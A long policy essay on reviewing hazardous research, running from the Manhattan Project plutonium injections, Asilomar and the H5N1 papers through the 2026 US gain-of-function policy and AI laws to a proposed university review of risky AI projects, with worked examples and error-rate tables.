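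By March 1945, urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers might already be over the one-microgram limit for plutonium. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with plutonium. Oppenheimer forwarded the recommendation, with his "personal endorsement", to Stafford Warren, the project's medical director. All three men were responsible for workers whom the data would protect, but not for the patients.

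Between 1945 and 1947, project researchers injected 18 patients with plutonium: eleven at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge. No one expected the injections to help the patients, and in 1995 President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) judged it unlikely that they had consented to such an experiment. A 1974 inquiry had examined the charts of 16 patients and found a record of consent in one. That patient was the only one injected after April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission began to require such records.

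The doctors expected no immediate effects from the plutonium, and apparently there were none. They knew it might cause cancer after ten or twenty years, and at Chicago, which used the highest doses, they chose only patients who were dying. Elsewhere, through less care or worse luck, some patients turned out to have been misdiagnosed, and a few of those at Rochester were alive more than twenty years later. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. It also accepted that the results were useful, since exposure estimates for most plutonium workers still depend on them.

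Even so, the committee called the experiments unethical, because the doctors had deceived people and used them merely as means to others' ends. It saw no reason the project could not have asked for volunteers. Members of the public had written to the commission offering to take part in radiation research.

In 1947 the commission required consent in future but kept the past injections secret, apparently from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The rule had little force without someone to check that doctors followed it. From 1953 to 1957 Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory injected eleven more patients with uranium. One had arrived unconscious after an injury, was never identified, and did not give consent. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than the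 secrecy and the later dishonesty.

In both cases the researchers estimated the physical danger with some care, then decided on their own to accept it for other people. A reviewer who only repeated their calculations would have added little. Reviewers needed to speak for the reactor's neighbours and ask whether the patients had agreed to the injections.

In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law review article, Johnson (2016) argues that government scientists are also bad at estimating risk. One of his cases is a particle collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory started up in 2000. The laboratory had commissioned a report that, using one model, put the chance of creating a particle that might destroy the Earth at no more than one in 10,000 and called this a comfortable margin. Johnson points out that a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000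 certain deaths, while regulators often step in when a private company creates a one in a million chance of killing one person. The comparison is a little unfair, because the laboratory's figure was an upper limit and its true estimate may have been far lower. Even so, a laboratory that wants to run an experiment should not decide what margin is comfortable.

Johnson would let judges review such decisions. In the *Progressive* case, a judge stopped a magazine article because the possible harm was so great, so judges might well err toward restriction.

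### Asilomar

Biologists began to review their own experiments before anybody had been hurt. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species, but nobody knew whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

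In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Universities that took its money had to set up biosafety committees to check experiments against the guidelines. These committees could see a project before it began, whereas Gregory Breit's readers in 1940 had seen only finished papers.

The scientists at Asilomar left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and the participants were mostly scientists invited by other scientists. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in 1976 it halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local citizens studied the matter for several months. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Its members had no more training in the subject than Hutchins had in physics, yet they did not give the automatic refusal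 that Compton had expected from him.

NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great. It could change them fairly easily because they were conditions on grants, not a statute. They are still in force half a century later, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and has lighter requirements for low-risk work.

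### The Fink report and the influenza papers

After the anthrax letters of 2001, concern shifted from accidents to misuse. A National Research Council committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The committee identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. It recommended that the existing biosafety committees review these experiments and that a national board advise them. The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not require universities to review projects for misuse until a decade later.

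The gap became obvious in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had funded both projects, and no rule had required a dual-use review before they began. Fouchier described his results at a conference before the papers reached *Science* and *Nature*.

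In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The request was not binding because the research was not classified. The plan also assumed that health officials and trusted scientists abroad would get the missing details privately, but the government found no workable way to arrange that. Breit had shared withheld work by mail in 1940, when export controls were not an obstacle.

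Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publication, which he did under protest.

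Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics replied that this benefit was speculative and that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The board could not settle either point by editing a manuscript. The results already existed when it had to decide, and two authors, two journals and several governments were waiting for its decision.

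### Policies from 2012 to 2024

The government issued its first policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. Later policies added reviewers and widened the range of research they had to look at.

| Date | Research covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | The federal agency that paid |
| September 2014 | The same | The university's own committee, then the agency |
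| 2017 | Work likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | A federal panel, before funding |
| May 2024 | Many more agents and kinds of experiment | The university and the agency, with a further federal review for the most dangerous work |

The 2014 policy introduced the institutional review entity, a committee within a research institution that assesses projects for dual-use risk. That October, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House also stopped new funding for some influenza and coronavirus research until December 2017.

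COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and brings substantial new burdens. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an order to replace it, so there was little time to see whether COGR was right.

### The policy of July 2026

Trump's order allowed 120 days for a replacement. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the lists of named agents and classifies research by what it could lead to. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven resemble Fink's but also include bringing back an extinct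 agent. Research that only might have such a result counts as "potential" gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after review.

A university group might want to study how tuberculosis responds to a new antibiotic. Doctors need to know how easily the bacteria will become resistant, but resistance to treatment is one of the seven results.

The lead researcher must first decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. Everyone who applies for federal life-sciences money must do this, so nearly all the answers will be no. A designated university official certifies the application, and the university attests that the researcher's answer is correct.

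If the policy might cover a project, the researcher takes it to the institutional review entity. The entity must have at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest, and the policy encourages universities to add people from the local community. The researcher and the entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application is submitted. This step is better than Compton's private decision, but it isn't fully independent, because most members will be the researcher's colleagues at a university that wants the grant.

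An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments where necessary so that they cannot become the forbidden kind. It may also include better computer security, limits on who enters the laboratory, or a promise to warn journals before submitting a paper.

The agency sends both documents to a single independent third-party panel that serves the whole government. Its members are to include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and specialists in security and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies may contribute information. The panel should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. The panel must report publicly on its recommendations every year, which none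 of the Manhattan Project's reviewers did in 1942.

Once the work begins, the review entity checks it at least once a year. If the tuberculosis group suspected that its research had entered the forbidden category, it would have to stop immediately and tell the university's contact, the review entity and the funding agency within 24 hours.

The panel may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At the full rate, a researcher who wrongly answered no four times would have a 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, chance of at least one audit. The policy sets no minimum rate, and at 5 per cent the chance falls to about 19 per cent. An auditor would also need to know enough biology to recognise the mistake.

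Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-sciences funding. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses. The penalties extend to researchers who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result they had not anticipated. This gives researchers a reason to be vigilant, but also a reason to leave the field, since nobody can promise to recognise every dangerous result.

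The largest gap is in privately funded research. A university with federal life-sciences funding must report its privately funded work of this kind once a year, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, because the requirements are conditions of federal funding. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to cover such companies.

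### Work done only on a computer

The U.S. Government policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when a researcher develops or uses software to design new biological agents. The only exception is work that involves a foreign country or institution of concern. If a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply.

A university group could train a DNA model like Evo 2 and publish the weights without review by the new panel. Its lead researcher would probably still have to file an attestation, since the policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics. The attestation would state that the project is outside the forbidden category, because that category requires work with a biological agent and a digital sequence doesn't count as one.

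There are good reasons to draw the line there. A design cannot infect anyone, most designs would not work, and a review of every biological model would include much ordinary medical research. Anyone who wants to make the agent will usually have to buy synthetic DNA, and screening that purchase offers a second chance to catch the agent. From 13 July 2027, NIH grant holders must buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

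But the line protects only against the researcher's own laboratory work. If the group publishes a design tool, somebody else can do the laboratory work with private money or in a country without such rules. The policy's definition of serious harm mentions information hazards, so its drafters knew that knowledge alone can be dangerous. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged universities to oversee computational models that could help design dangerous agents. Its successor leaves the matter to a White House group that will monitor developments involving both biology and AI, and extending review to AI research would need a separate decision.

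### What has happened since July

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the panel, until 18 October 2026, and 120 days to issue detailed guidance, until 17 November, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to establish their review entities. In late November, after the 120-day deadline, Harvard still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

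In June 2025, NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to the notice quoted by the University of Maine. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that all the projects NIH flagged then will stay paused until the agency has its own rules. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that about 40 projects are affected, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to make up so much of a list of pandemic threats, because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other paused projects concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

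These researchers have waited well over a year for a review that is supposed to take three months. A doctoral student on one of the projects could have lost a third of the time for a thesis, whatever the panel decides.

### How well review works

There is no evidence yet about delays, consistency or safety under the new policy, because NIH has not issued the rules for reviewing the projects it paused. Under the older policies, NIH flagged about ten projects out of several hundred when it first searched its grants in 2012, and the federal panel that began work after 2017 considered only a handful in its first five years. The government kept the panel members' names secret.

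Such low counts could mean that dangerous projects are rare or that agencies failed to refer them. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gave some support to the second explanation. The health department's test was whether a funder could "reasonably anticipate" a more dangerous pathogen, and the office found that the department had not made clear what this meant in practice. NIH had decided, for instance, that a grant for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan did not need the panel's review, and critics still dispute that decision.

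There also seems to be no public study that compares accidents or misuse with and without project review. Such a study would be difficult because serious cases are rare and the statistics don't show which projects a committee improved. Genetic engineering has had a good safety record since 1976, but NIH relaxed its rules because the work had proved less risky than people feared, so the committees don't deserve all the credit.

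Practitioners mostly argue about the boundary between permitted and prohibited research. In the health department's summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR promises "a single, clear standard". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that stopping the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad but would rather pay for safer laboratories and training at home than prohibit research. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told the Chinese article's reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

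The more telling criticism comes from Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this work. He thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The text supports his concern. It says benefits should count when research contributes to a vaccine or treatment, but it prohibits the dangerous category outright. It also allows "potential" research after a reviewer approves a risk plan, but defines that plan as not being a plan for allowing such research. After reading all twelve pages, the tuberculosis group could still be unsure which answer to attest to.

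## Applying project review to university AI research

The life-sciences policy classifies research by what it could lead to, while American laws on frontier AI cover developers according to their computing use and revenue. These laws mostly require documents when a developer releases a model, and they don't require anyone to review a project before it starts.

### What reaches a university now

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, if some of the development or use happens in the state. These developers must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $500 million in annual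 revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities shared computing. Read literally, the exemption covers Columbia but not Princeton, although the law would apply to Princeton only if it trained a model above the threshold and somebody used that model in New York. Public universities in other states may fall outside the law anyway, because it defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body. According to Baker McKenzie, an earlier version from June 2025 attached a condition about later transfers to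 the university exemption. The amended exemption has no such condition, so it is less clear how the law treats a model that starts as academic research and then passes to a company.

Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shows that SB 53 has the same threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as the RAISE Act but no academic exemption. The revenue test would not exempt a rich private university either, because it counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI, and Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year. Only the computing threshold keeps Stanford out, so if a group there trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the university could face the same duties as a large company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that SB 53 may apply to developers outside California because it does not expressly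 limit its scope to the state.

Most academic work on large models adapts one that a company has already trained. Both states count later training towards the total. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, so a group that downloads a very large model and trains it a little further is probably not covered.

The European Union's AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university could lose this protection by releasing a model for general use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American state thresholds, and a machine like Horizon could reach it.

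The federal government's main step so far has been an executive order of June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order expressly creates no licensing system. The resulting framework reportedly leaves out open models (the fullest public account is Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*), so a university that posts its weights for anyone to download would have nothing to submit.

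The order could still affect universities indirectly. Campus Technology points out that the government could expect participation from applicants for contracts or research funding, and universities depend on federal grants more than most developers do. The process they would join has few safeguards. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies, promises developers the results only "as appropriate" and gives them little ability to challenge a designation. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeal developers would have.

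Congress has a broader bill before it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would apply to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither its definitions nor the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions an exemption for universities. A university that crossed the threshold would have to publish a report on each model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend its work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, such as annual audits, would begin at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, which practically no university would reach. The bill would also override state laws of this kind,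 so New York's exemption would matter very little.

An official at the Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If better algorithms let universities train dangerous models with less computing than the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### Reviews that universities and conferences have tried

Every American university that receives federal money for research on people already has an institutional review board, which checks the risks to participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. In a chatbot study, a board would therefore check whether volunteers had agreed to talk to the chatbot, but not what strangers might do with it afterwards.

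Stanford set up a separate process to fill this gap. Since 2020, researchers who want grants from its AI institute have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review. They write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. A faculty panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers get their money only after they complete the review.

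Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and other Stanford researchers evaluated the review's first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Judging by the margins of error, only about 26 researchers answered, and the true share who thought the review had influenced their design could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The people who built the review also evaluated it, and some respondents may have hoped for another grant from the same institute. Still, the answers are good evidence that AI researchers will tolerate a review when it comes with funding and a conversation. The survey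 did not measure whether the review prevented harm.

Conferences review papers much later, after the research is done. In 2020 NeurIPS sent a few technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced its compulsory statement on possible harms with a checklist. Ethics reviewers can make authors remove a dataset or explain a risk.

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that AI researchers might assess risks at the start of a project, as medical researchers do. Early assessment could identify a few directions not worth pursuing, which would reduce the need to restrict publication. They also noted that this is difficult because much AI research develops general capabilities with many uses. In 2024 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis of the French atomic energy commission proposed adapting the dual-use categories of the life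 sciences to large language models. The main American proposals of 2026 deal with finished models and the companies that make them.

### How a project review could work

A university could build a review process from existing pieces, but it would first need to decide what triggers a review. Screening applications for time on the university's computers as well as grant applications would cover privately funded work that a grant condition misses. In either application, the lead researcher could answer a few questions. Could the result substantially help someone design a harmful biological agent? Could it find or exploit flaws in software that other people run? Will the system be able to act outside the laboratory's own network? Regardless of the model's size, a yes to any question would send the project to reviewers, as would an unexpected development during the work that changed an answer.

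Two reviewers might be enough for most projects. One should know the hazard and work at another university, and the other should come from the home university but have no stake in the grant. In its advice on company models, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer seeks the least demanding evaluator, and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Universities could likewise assign reviewers at random from a shared list.

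The reviewers should report before the group gets its money or computing time, perhaps within 30 days. If they miss the deadline, the project should probably go ahead, to avoid a long delay like the one NIH's paused grants faced. The reviewers should review the project again before the group releases weights or code, since nobody knows at the outset what a trained system will be able to do.

Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with changes, or withhold the university's funding and computers. The changes might concern the training data, how the experiments are isolated, or how the work is released. Reviewers should not be able to order a researcher to keep quiet. A state university is part of the government, so such an order would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint.

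The FRONTIER Act is a better model for appeals than the June order. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce has to justify an emergency order at a hearing, the developer can go to court, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. A researcher whose project the university had refused could likewise appeal to three outsiders, and the committee would have to justify its decision to them. The refusal could also lapse unless the committee renewed it with new reasons.

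Each year, the university should publish how many projects it screened, reviewed, changed and refused, and how long the process took. Without these figures, outsiders could judge the review no better than they could judge the federal panel on dangerous pathogens. Details of the hazards could stay in a confidential file.

### Three projects

Suppose three groups at one university apply for project review. The first has an idea for a training method that would halve the cost of training any language model to a given level of ability. The second wants to train a model that designs biological sequences, to help develop treatments, and to publish the model's weights. The third is building an agent that searches widely used software for unknown flaws.

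Project review would be almost useless for the training method. As with the student's tenfold saving, any harm would depend on who adopted the method and what they trained with it, not on the details of the project, so reviewers would write much the same report about every method that saves computing. They also couldn't ask for changes that would reduce the risk. Using different data would not help, and limiting the method to harmless models would itself require a major discovery. Reviewers could only approve all such projects or refuse them all, and they could do either without reviewing each one.

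A large saving would still matter to the officials who set computing thresholds, because more models would fall below the thresholds. A university could tell these officials about such savings after its researchers published them. This would not slow the method's spread, but it would help the government track how much a threshold still covers.

Reviewers can describe the particular way the biological model could be misused before the work begins. They can ask which data would teach the model about agents that harm people, and whether a model for developing treatments needs those data. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Other researchers have since shown that further training can restore some of the missing ability, so reviewers should not rely on excluding data alone. They could also ask for qualified people to test the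 trained model, and for the group to give approved users access to it before deciding whether to release the weights. However, restricted access would shut out some honest laboratories, and a vaccine researcher might want the missing data. A virologist and a biosecurity specialist can discuss these trade-offs for a specific project.

Other reviews would probably miss it. The model would probably use far less than 10²⁶ operations, and the laws on frontier AI apply only to models designed for a wide range of tasks. The federal life-sciences policy excludes work done purely on a computer.

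The third project's danger and benefit come from the same ability, since an agent that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. In its summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that AI models can find unknown flaws, write programs that exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. The reviewers know that an attack would harm the people who run the software, and that the programmers who maintain it could prevent this. They could require the group to test the agent only on isolated copies of the software, report the flaws it finds to the maintainers, and leave out the part that turns a flaw into a working attack unless the research depends on it.

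Deciding when to release the agent is harder. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Suppose the agent finds 200 flaws in programs that volunteers maintain, and the volunteers can repair 20 a month. After 90 days, 140 flaws would remain, and anyone who downloaded the agent could use it to look for them. A reviewer might therefore delay the release until the flaws are repaired, which would take ten months, or ask the group to help write the repairs. Ten months is a long time in a doctoral student's career, and another group could release a similar agent before then. If that happens, the student should be allowed to ask for an earlier date.

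### False alarms and missed hazards

Hazardous projects, like leakers, are probably rare, so most of the projects that a screen flags would be harmless. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 projects are hazardous, and a set of screening questions flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4 hazardous projects and about 50 harmless ones. Only about one in fourteen of the groups that had to explain themselves would be doing anything hazardous.

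This would be tolerable if a flag only led to a closer look, but not if it stopped the work. Suppose that in the second stage the two reviewers give each flagged project a full reading, recognise 90 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly hold back 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous projects (5) | Harmless projects (995) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screening questions | 4 | about 50 |
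| Still held after the full reading | 3.6 | about 5 |
| Free to go ahead unchanged | 1.4 | about 990 |

The second stage cuts the false alarms from 50 to 5, and two in five of the projects it holds are hazardous. But it sometimes clears a project that the questions had rightly caught, so the review now finds an average of 3.6 hazardous projects instead of 4. Even a more careful second stage could not catch the one hazardous project that the questions missed.

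A university that worried more about missed hazards could ask broader questions. If these questions caught 95 per cent of hazardous projects and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the others, the full review would find about 4.3 of the 5 hazardous projects. But the reviewers would have to read about 204 projects instead of 54, and would wrongly hold about 20. At 20 hours a project, their work would grow from roughly 1,100 hours to 4,100. Random audits are a poor substitute for broader questions. The original questions leave 946 projects unflagged, including one hazardous project, and an auditor who checked a tenth of them would have a one in ten chance of picking the hazardous one.

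These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI research. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. Both would depend heavily on the group's own description of its project, so if the description left out the dangerous part, the reviewers could easily miss it too. That is a reason to let them question the researchers in person, as Stanford's panel could, and to review the project again before release.

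### Who wants what

The broadest position is that governments should control capability work as such. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to holding it. A draft treaty they published with two colleagues in November 2025 would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, because such research would undermine the treaty's limits on computing. Their position is consistent, because if the aim is to stop AI from becoming more capable, a reviewer doesn't need to foresee how anyone will misuse a particular method, and the first of the three projects is forbidden. But this prohibition depends on accepting their view of the danger and on other countries joining. It would work badly as project review. If 400 of the 1,000 projects were capability work, the reviewers would spend most of their time on projects like the first, about which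 they could say nothing useful.

Anthropic wants developers to test for four hazards: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants these tests to be mandatory. The tests apply to trained models, and the government's possible powers mainly concern deployment, so review would happen largely at release. The list would cover the subjects of the second and third projects but not the first. None of the projects would be reviewed, though, because the proposal applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper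 to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

Release is a good time to test a system, because the system is finished, but it is late to discover that the group should have left out some of its data. By then the group can only retrain the model or keep it private. Retraining may cost a company millions of dollars, and a doctoral student may not have the computing time or enough years of funding left to do it.

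Others would leave universities alone. A policy paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules based on a model's characteristics quickly go out of date, and that regulators should supervise the large businesses that build the most powerful models. This makes sense for dangers that only a very large developer can create, but a smaller developer could build the biological model in the second project.

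In May 2025 a coalition that included the free-market R Street Institute opposed the RAISE Act altogether. Its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, asked why the bill exempted Empire AI if models were inherently dangerous, and took the exemption as an implicit admission that the regulation was unnecessary. The question is fair, since a model does not become safer because a university trained it. But the inconsistency could equally be a reason to drop the exemption. The exemption can also be defended on practical grounds, because academic groups rarely train anything near the threshold and would gain little from having to prove that they are below it.

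### Objections to reviewing university projects

If a university made AI research slow and uncertain, some of it would move to companies or to other countries. Most new PhDs in the field already go to industry, and a professor who wanted to avoid a campus committee could do the work through a start-up. The senators who questioned the June order similarly argued that unpredictable restrictions on companies could push customers towards Chinese models. How much research would move depends on how many projects the review delays. Under the narrower questions, about 950 of every 1,000 groups would only have to fill in a short form, and few people would change jobs over that. The groups building biological models or agents that find flaws would have more reason to leave, and they are the ones it matters most to keep. A company would face no equivalent review of a biological model, so the objection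 is partly right for these projects. A university can respond only by making its review quick and offering something a start-up may lack, such as advice from people who know the hazard.

Whether reviewers would have the expertise depends on the subject. Virologists and computer security researchers have studied the misuse of their own fields for decades, and many work at universities. Small universities may have none, which is another reason for a shared list. No such experts exist for general training methods, because they would need to know what unknown people will do with cheaper computing. The government's new tests of cyber abilities are classified, so a campus reviewer of the third project would have to use public tests to judge how dangerous the agent was, or ask a federal agency for help.

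The people who would run the review also have reasons to be lenient. A university wants grants, publications and famous researchers, and its committee members have to keep working with the people they review. Universities have a political interest too. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that an industry and academic group whose members included New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon ran advertisements against the RAISE Act in late 2025. Some of these universities may not have approved of the campaign, and a university that opposed the law could still review its own research carefully. But legislators who knew about the advertisements might reasonably want more than a university's promise to do so.

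Outside reviewers, published figures and audits would each make leniency harder to hide. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the organisations that check the largest companies to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry before they could get a licence. A similar rule for university reviewers would disqualify many computer science professors, who consult for AI companies, hold shares in them or use computing donated by them. A university could start with a weaker rule that bars reviewers with a financial interest in the project or in a company that would profit from it, and disclose reviewers' other ties to the industry.
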